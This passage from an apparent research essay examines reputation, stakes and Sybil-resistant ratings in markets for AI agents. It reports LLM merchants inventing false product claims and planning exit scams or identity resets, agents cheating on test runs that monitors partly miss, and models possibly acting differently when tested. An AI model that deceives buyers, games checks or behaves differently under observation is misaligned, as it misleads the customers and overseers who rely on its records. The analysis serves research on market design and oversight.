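which is 0.95 if players stay for ten periods and 0.89 if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. The cost of suspicion falls on honest newcomers, and it grows with their share of the market. A market full of briefly used agents would bear more of it than one where agents keep the same names for years.

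Newcomers' dues can take other forms, such as lower prices or sending the goods first. Friedman and Resnick note that a slow start, in which newcomers handle only small jobs, wastes more than dues that go to veterans. With software, a slow start may also do less to deter operators from switching names. An operator can put hundreds of names through probation at once and keep the finished ones in reserve, which no human newcomer can do. Charging dues in money for each name avoids this weakness.

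Friedman and Resnick explain why an entry fee, the simplest form of money dues, may not work: a fee high enough to deter the rich can exclude the poor. Suppose the rich value money at a hundredth of what the poor do. At α = 0.1, a fee must exceed 100 to stop rich players from cheating and paying again to re-enter, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation. Operators of AI agents probably differ at least this much in wealth.

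Their preferred remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs a new name without seeing it, much as a person can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant can then prove that this is their only such name, but the intermediary doesn't know which name it is. Anyone without such a name looks suspicious, so honest players all choose to have one.

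The remedy assumes that the intermediary can count applicants. It can count people, and perhaps firms, but there is no natural way to count AI agents, since an operator can start another copy at will. The name would have to belong to the operator, and all of the operator's agents would share one record.

### Names that an operator can sell

An operator with a good record can also sell it. In Tadelis's model (*What's in a Name?*, 1999), a firm's only asset is its name, and clients don't notice when the name changes owners. A market for names always exists in this model, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names.

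Being able to sell a name can improve conduct before the sale. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2001) considered sellers who work for two periods and then retire. Some are good at the job, while opportunistic sellers succeed only if they make an effort. An opportunist has no reason to make an effort in his last period unless he can sell his name. If he can, success raises its price, and he works as hard as a young seller. The chance to sell removes the last-round problem that made borrowers default in the laboratory, and it would give an operator about to close down a reason to keep its agent honest.

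This incentive makes names less informative. Suppose half of all sellers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are opportunists who make no effort and always fail. Customers pay in advance what they expect a job to be worth, and a success is worth 1. If names can't be sold, every name with a success behind it belongs to a good seller and earns 0.8. A new name earns only 0.3, because sellers who failed have taken new names too. Now let retiring sellers sell their successful names to newcomers, and suppose good and opportunistic newcomers buy in proportion to their numbers. Half of the successful names in use then belong to the good sellers who earned them, and half to newcomers who bought them, only half of whom are good. A successful name now earns 0.6 and a new one 0.27, so the premium for a successful name falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

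Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, studied which firms buy which names. Competent firms tend to buy names with average reputations, which they can improve. Inept firms find it more profitable to buy very good reputations and use them up, or to buy poor ones. The best records thus especially attract buyers who will do the least to maintain them, and a customer who chooses an agent for its outstanding record runs the most risk if the record has just changed hands.

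Tadelis found that if clients can see when names change owners, the market for names may collapse, removing retiring sellers' incentive to maintain a good reputation. Transfers of an agent's identity between blockchain addresses are visible, but an operator can avoid this by selling the company that holds the identity or the secret key that controls the address. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, which ERC-8004 keeps constant, from its economic identity, the party behind it, which the standard doesn't establish.

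### Taking the money and starting again

An operator may do better still by using the name for one large theft. *Tempting the Agent* models this choice. A record has a score, which is the average rating, and a depth, which measures how much recent evidence supports the score. Both lie between 0 and 1, and together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. A high score with almost no history brings in little business, and so does a long history of bad ratings.

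In each period the operator can run the agent honestly, collect a fee on the volume and decide how much effort to spend on quality. Or it can steal a share of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent, pay to start again, and continue with a much weaker record. A good record therefore deters theft by raising the future fees that the operator would lose, but also encourages it by raising the sum that the operator can steal today.

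The simplest comparison covers one period and leaves out the cost of effort. Let *v* be the volume, θ the share of it that the operator can take, *f* the fee and *r* the cost of restarting. The market may also require a stake, a deposit equal to a fraction *s* of the volume, which the operator forfeits if it cheats. Holding the stake costs an honest operator a fraction *a* of its size, because the money could have earned something elsewhere. Cheating beats a period of honest income when

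[θ − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*)] × *v* > *r*.

Suppose the operator can take half the volume, the fee is 0.05 and a restart costs 0.1. Without a stake, the bracket is 0.45, and cheating is profitable once the volume exceeds 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22. With a stake of 0.3 that costs 0.05 to hold, the bracket falls to 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.285 = 0.165, and the threshold rises to about 0.61. The last column of the table gives the depth at which an agent with a score of 0.9 reaches the threshold. It uses the formula from Gatta and colleagues' numerical examples, in which volume is the square root of score times depth, capped at 1.

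| Stake as a share of volume | Volume above which cheating beats one period's honest income | Depth of record at which an agent with a score of 0.9 gets there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | Never | Never |

This comparison overstates the temptation to cheat because it ignores the operator's later fees. Gatta and colleagues obtained an exact answer for the limiting case in which records barely change from one period to the next. An honest agent then earns the same fee forever, and an operator that restarts stays at the bottom. With the figures above, no stake and a discount factor of 0.8, honesty is worth 0.05*v*/0.2, or 0.25*v*. Cheating brings 0.5*v* at once, minus the 0.1 cost of restarting, plus later fees worth 0.002 if a new name attracts a volume of 0.01. Cheating therefore pays when *v* is above about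 0.39. At a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 1.0*v* and cheating never pays.

In this limit, a better record makes an operator less trustworthy if θ exceeds *f*/(1 − δ), and more trustworthy if θ is below it. Here δ is the discount factor, and *f*/(1 − δ) is the present value of all future fees on each unit of volume. If the fee is 0.05 and the theft is 0.5, the operator steals the equivalent of ten periods' fees. A better record then increases the temptation to steal if δ is below 0.9 and strengthens discipline if δ is above 0.9.

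The limiting case also assumes that a thief never recovers, so it is less reassuring about busy agents than it seems. Their operators are very patient, since the discount factor approaches 1 as clients arrive more often, according to Gatta and colleagues. But if a restarted agent gets no business for five periods and then regains its old volume, theft costs a very patient operator only five periods' fees, or 0.25*v*. Theft brings in 0.45*v* − 0.1 more than a period of honest work, so it pays whenever the volume is above 0.5, and more patience doesn't help. If recovery takes more than seven periods, a patient operator never steals at any volume up to 1. Reputation thus protects customers only if a new name takes long enough to establish, which is the purpose of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

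### What the numerical results add

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem numerically, for records that change at a realistic pace. In their baseline, the operator can take 70% of the volume and the fee is 6%. As the required stake rose, cheating was generally the better choice at a smaller share of the possible combinations of score and depth. That share was also smaller for more patient operators. The computed boundary almost matched the formula when records changed very slowly, but the difference grew as new evidence gained more weight. The temptation to cheat could then rise with the record in some places and fall in others.

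In their comparison of punishments, an operator that must restart under a new name after cheating generally has less reason to cheat than one that can keep its old name with a worse score. This is because one bad rating lowers an average only slightly, and later ratings soon offset it. If each new rating has a weight of 10% in the score, a single rating of zero lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81, and the agent loses about 5% of its business. A market that treats a theft as one more bad review therefore hardly punishes it. The result assumes that the market can force a restart. If operators can choose whether to restart, a new name is an extra option and can't make cheating less attractive.

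A serious limitation of the model is that customers send business according to a fixed formula, even at volumes where the operator would gain by robbing them. Customers who worked through the operator's choice would hold back before the volume reached that threshold. The 0.39 in the example can therefore be read as a limit on the total volume that customers should let the agent handle at a discount factor of 0.8. No single customer controls that total, so a platform would have to enforce the limit.

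The model also leaves out noise and uncertainty about types. It replaces individual ratings with their average effect and assumes that every theft damages the record. These assumptions suit an agent that disappears with its customers' money, but not one that does slightly worse work than it promised, which is the case the theory of noisy records was built for.

### What a stake can and cannot replace

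A stake directly reduces the gain from cheating, and its effect doesn't depend on the operator's future business. With the earlier figures and a discount factor of 0.8, a stake of 0.3 that costs 0.04 to hold removes the temptation to cheat at every volume up to 1. Gatta and colleagues assume that the stake costs less to hold than the fee brings in, because otherwise honest operators would lose money as volume grew. They leave larger costs for future work.

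Within that limit, if the stake costs more per period than 1 − δ, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a strong record, because it takes more out of honest income. In the limiting case, though, it never makes an honest operator cheat. To reduce this cost, Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

Stakes also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues proved that, if operators never cheat, their best level of effort falls or stays the same as the stake goes up, because each extra unit of business brings in less. It also falls as the score rises, because further improvement attracts less new business, and rises with the depth of the record, because a good score then counts for more. They conclude that a market should set the stake no higher than preventing theft requires.

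Somebody must also decide when an operator forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to forfeitable bonds partly because a bond needs a central authority to judge who has misbehaved, and many internet users distrust such authorities. Because results are noisy, careful operators sometimes produce bad ones. If every bad result forfeits a stake, a careful operator loses as much on average as a firm that relies on the threat of losing customers. When the signals are poorest, that loss equals everything the operator would save by being careless.

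When customers stop using an agent, the value of that trade is lost, but a forfeited stake can be paid to the customers, who can then afford higher fees. This also gives customers a reason to report bad results that never happened, so the fairness of the penalty depends on the accuracy of their reports.

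## Do the records of AI agents carry reliable information?

Forfeiting a stake is fair only if the reports that justify it are accurate, and buyers who choose an agent by its record rely on the same kind of reports. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes reputation in markets for AI labour as both an "informational force" and a "disciplining force". A record informs buyers only if good and bad conduct produce different signals. It disciplines an agent only if the agent or its operator behaves better to protect the record.

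### The case for relying on records

Software can keep much fuller records than a restaurant can. Tomašev and colleagues describe a tamper-proof ledger that records, for each completed task, whether the agent succeeded, what resources it used, whether it kept to its deadline and limits, and how the client judged the result. Each client sets its own standard for each job, so an agent with an excellent record may still fall short of what a risky job requires.

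In their scheme, an agent gains authority as its record improves. An agent with a weak record has a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record works almost unsupervised. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system withdraws its permissions at once. The cap matters most early on, because it limits what clients can lose while they are still learning about the agent.

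Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate a simple record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Suppose one agent fails 1% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, and only 5% of its jobs are hard. Its overall failure rate is 1.95%. Another agent also fails 1% of easy jobs but only 5% of hard ones. Half of its jobs are hard, so its overall failure rate is 3%. A client who compares overall failure rates will pick the worse agent.

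Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a specific skill. A client that needs a legal document translated would look for a credential in legal translation from an issuer it trusts. When one agent hires another, it can sign a report on the other's work and pass it to its own client, which then has to judge only how well the first agent checks its suppliers. They also want audits to separate an agent's own failures from the effects of malicious instructions, so that an agent doesn't lose a good record for following a client's instructions.

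The reliability of all these records depends on the people or agents who write them. A signature proves who wrote an entry, but not that the signer ever dealt with the agent or described the result truthfully.

### What an open registry contains

The ERC-8004 standard puts part of this idea into practice. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The study found no working version of the standard's third registry, which is meant for independent checks, so operators could not yet use it to prove that an agent runs a fixed program.

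Many of the reviewers appeared to be Sybil identities, meaning many identities that one party runs and passes off as independent participants.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
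| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about a fifth of registered agents had any rating. Without the flagged ratings, about 6,000 agents, or 3.5% of those registered, still had a record.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts trace back to the same source of money. Strangers may sometimes share a source, so the true share of Sybil identities could be lower than the share they flagged. But the ratings look doubtful for other reasons too. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task, and one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

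Removing flagged ratings from agents that also had other ratings typically lowered their scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Many reviewers worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores and labels, which suggests automated rating more than a campaign for particular agents.

The scores also lack a common scale. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, while some entries are yes-or-no checks or revenue in dollars. An average of such entries has no clear meaning.

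A rating costs the reviewer only a transaction fee. On each blockchain, one more top rating would lift the median agent's score above 90. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating.

Such low costs undermine the theory's identification condition, which requires different conduct to produce different signals in the long run. Suppose a careful seller satisfies 90% of customers and a careless one satisfies 10%. If the careless seller adds eight fake favourable ratings for every genuine rating, its average also reaches 90%. At the median fee on Base, that costs about two cents per customer. Buyers who look only at the average then can't tell the two sellers apart, however many ratings they read.

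Not every market is like an early open registry, since a platform that handles payments itself can refuse ratings from people who never bought anything. The designers of ERC-8004 expected others to build services that filter reviewers, so that users would not rely on the raw average, but no such services had appeared by May. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable transaction, limiting each reviewer's influence, and making that influence more expensive when more money is at stake. Tying ratings to transactions makes false ratings more expensive but still possible, because an operator can buy from itself and lose only the fees.

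*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets by October 2026. It proposes limiting what buyers can lose instead of trying to sort real ratings from false ones. Each agent extends a fixed amount of credit to agents it trusts, and a payment goes through only if chains with enough unused credit connect the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have extended two credits of 10 to a fraudster, honest buyers can't have more than 20 at risk in total, even if the fraudster creates thousands of identities that give one another unlimited credit. Good feedback frees the credit for reuse, while bad feedback uses it up.

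In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is a lot in a market where half of the agents had earned $0.70 or less. The limit depends on honest agents being careful about whom they give credit to, so they still need a way to judge newcomers.

### Do ratings change what agents do?

Even accurate ratings may not improve an agent's conduct. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), using a simulated market of 30 merchants, each run by a language model. The products came from the catalogues of real brands. In each round, a merchant saw some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings, and then wrote its own listing. The experimenters had the full list of true features, so they could measure the share of a merchant's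 added claims that were false.

The simulated platform received only complaints. Some misled buyers did not complain, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. The platform turned the complaints into a star rating, and merchants with lower ratings sold less.

Telling the merchants to be honest did little. When they also had to compete for sales, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, and only a warning about the reputation penalty helped much. It helped only two of the four models.

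They then ran four versions of the market to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of a reminder.

| Did complaints lower the rating? | Note to the merchant | Share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | A general note that does not mention ratings | Changed by 4 percentage points at most |
| Yes | The same general note | Almost no further change |
| Yes | A note, once the rating has fallen, to watch ratings and sales and to reconsider recent choices | 17 to 62 points lower than with the general note and no penalty |

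The falling rating alone reduced the merchants' sales but barely changed what they wrote. The reminder, which never mentioned honesty or false claims, reduced false claims by 57 and 62 points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. Explaining in every round that false claims would hurt the rating and then sales was less effective, and left the share of false claims near one half.

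These merchants therefore did not behave like the theory's normal type, which works out for itself how its conduct affects its future payoff. The platform sets the rating, but the operator normally decides what notes its agent receives. An operator that is losing sales has a reason to add such a reminder or switch models. The experiment had no operators to make that choice, so it shows that a rating can discipline an agent with the right set-up, but not how many agents would be set up that way.

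The rating still steered buyers away from merchants that kept lying. It also avoided most of the harm that undeserved penalties do to honest firms in the theory. About 5% of an honest merchant's satisfied customers complained by mistake, and the platform ignored complaint rates up to 7.5%. Honest merchants kept all of their sales with this allowance, but only 89% to 96% under the rules without one. The allowance works because the platform judges a complaint rate rather than a single result, so chance errors partly cancel out.

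A merchant could lie just enough to stay under 7.5%. Yang and colleagues calculated that a merchant doing this perfectly would mislead about 2.3% of buyers. The language models they told to try it lied too often and lost their ratings. The protection fails if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may respond to ratings differently.

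### Ratings with and without a stake

A second experiment in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for every buyer and seller. A seller that described its products honestly earned $4 on a high-quality one and $1 on a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and lost the buyer $4. With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed the product in an average of 45.8 sales per run, or about 13% of all sales.

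In another version of the market, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a stake of $8. A buyer who found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and receive the stake. A challenged lie lost the seller $2 overall, so selling high quality honestly earned more as long as buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Misdescribed sales fell to 14.0 per run, or 3% of the total, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Each version had only five runs, and the number of misdescribed sales varied a lot between them. When Lei and colleagues told sellers they were in a price war, the stakes made little difference, with 8.0 misdescribed sales per run with stakes and 9.8 with ratings alone.

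Since both versions of the market had ratings, comparing them can't isolate the effect of ratings. In the first round, before any ratings existed, sellers offered about 48 low-quality products, compared with 10 to 13 in each later round. Ratings may have improved their conduct, or the sellers may have learned that high quality paid better.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans. Every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, like the borrowers in the lending experiments, and 63% intended to start again under a new identity. But the number of low-quality products did not jump in the last rounds, so a model's stated plans can be a poor guide to what it does.

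Telling a model that others will see its choice can make it cooperate more. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small, openly available models in one-round versions of the prisoners' dilemma, the game of cooperation and betrayal that Kreps and colleagues analysed. In some trials, the models were told that their choice would go on a public record visible to future partners. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in those trials, and ordinary models 3.9 points more often. The game had no later rounds, so a better record could not earn the models more points. The increase may therefore come from habits they learned in training. If so, they resemble people who treat strangers well in laboratory games for reasons other than reputation.

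Agents can also share information in ordinary language. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) in which language-model agents with selfish goals could send public messages about how others had behaved. This gossip could sustain cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before deciding what to do.

### Do agents use ratings when they buy?

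Sellers gain little from a good record if buyers ignore it. The models in *SODE* cooperated more often with a partner who had a high public score than with one who had a low score, by 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the others. A partner's record affected the models' choices far more than the knowledge that their own choices would be recorded.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) is a harder test because some sellers lie. It simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 steps. A single fraudster ran some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When a fraudulent seller's rating fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

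The ratings carried information, since honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the fraudster's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this gap systematically. Even so, the fraudster received only 10% to 17% of the revenue when it ran nine of the 12 sellers. Honest sellers also lost business, because buyers made about six bids per step instead of the ten they made when only three sellers were fraudulent.

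Karten and colleagues told some buyers to compare each car's price with the quality its seller claimed, and to check whether the seller's rating matched the description. When half of the sellers were fraudulent, these instructions cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%, and buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

Buyers that believe false descriptions also produce unreliable ratings. Yang and colleagues showed four models pairs of listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Even the most sceptical model chose the false listing 80% of the time when the listing had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. If such a buyer never checks the product against the listing, it has no reason to complain, and the seller's record won't show the false claims.

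### A good record at a different job

Even genuine ratings from careful buyers can mislead someone who wants an agent for a different kind of work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, argue that being good at fixing software bugs does not show that an agent is good at finding security holes. They propose keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to results that someone checked thoroughly.

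In their example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, plus ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all reviewed by experts. A single score would favour the first agent because it has far more jobs and a higher success rate. Separate records for each type of work would favour the second, and the first would have to put up a larger stake or lose the job.

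Chishti and colleagues have not yet tested this proposal in a market. They note that there is no standard way to measure how strong a check is, and that new agents would start with no record in any category.

Separate records also contain less evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, an 85% success rate over 30 audits is consistent with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. The second agent is the better choice for the $10 million program, but given its record, it could still fail almost one audit in three.

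### How many runs a buyer needs

How much evidence a buyer needs depends on how rare the bad conduct is and how reliably it is detected. For example, one hypothetical agent might cheat in 0.8% of its attempts at a task, and another in 4.1%.

Suppose a buyer doesn't know which of these two rates applies to an agent, and that the true rate is 0.8%. If the buyer learns of every case of cheating, the average evidence from one run is the relative entropy between the two rates:

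0.008 × log(0.008/0.041) + 0.992 × log(0.992/0.959) ≈ 0.0205.

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the buyer needs log evidence of 4.6, the natural log of 100, which takes about 225 runs on average. One case of cheating cancels the evidence from about 48 clean runs. If the true rate is 4.1%, the buyer needs only about 133 runs to reach the same odds in the other direction, because cheating is then more common and each case is strong evidence.

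An agent that serves one customer a minute completes 225 runs in under four hours. A household agent that does one job a week needs more than four years, and its operator may well change the model in that time. If an agent does five kinds of work and the buyer needs a separate record for each, the total rises to about 1,125 runs. Separate records matter because an average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 equally common scenarios could mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

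Real detection is imperfect. For its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to check each test run for cheating. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. A monitor may also flag honest runs by mistake. The table shows how many runs a buyer needs in each case if the true rate is 0.8% and the buyer knows the monitor's accuracy.

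| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | Honest runs that it flags by mistake | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 225 |
| Half | None | 456 |
| All | 2% | 403 |
| Half | 2% | 1,204 |
| One in ten | None | 2,305 |

Missed cheating and false alarms together make a record less informative than either does alone. When detection misses half of the cheating and flags 2% of honest runs, most flags are false alarms, and the buyer needs more than five times as many runs as with perfect detection.

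Larger records help distinguish two agents only if the monitor is equally good at catching both. Suppose it catches every case of cheating by an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs, but only a fifth of the cases by one that cheats in 4.1%, perhaps because the second agent's methods are harder to spot. Both agents then have a recorded cheating rate of about 0.8%, and more runs will not tell them apart. More test runs also won't help if models act differently when they judge that they are being tested.
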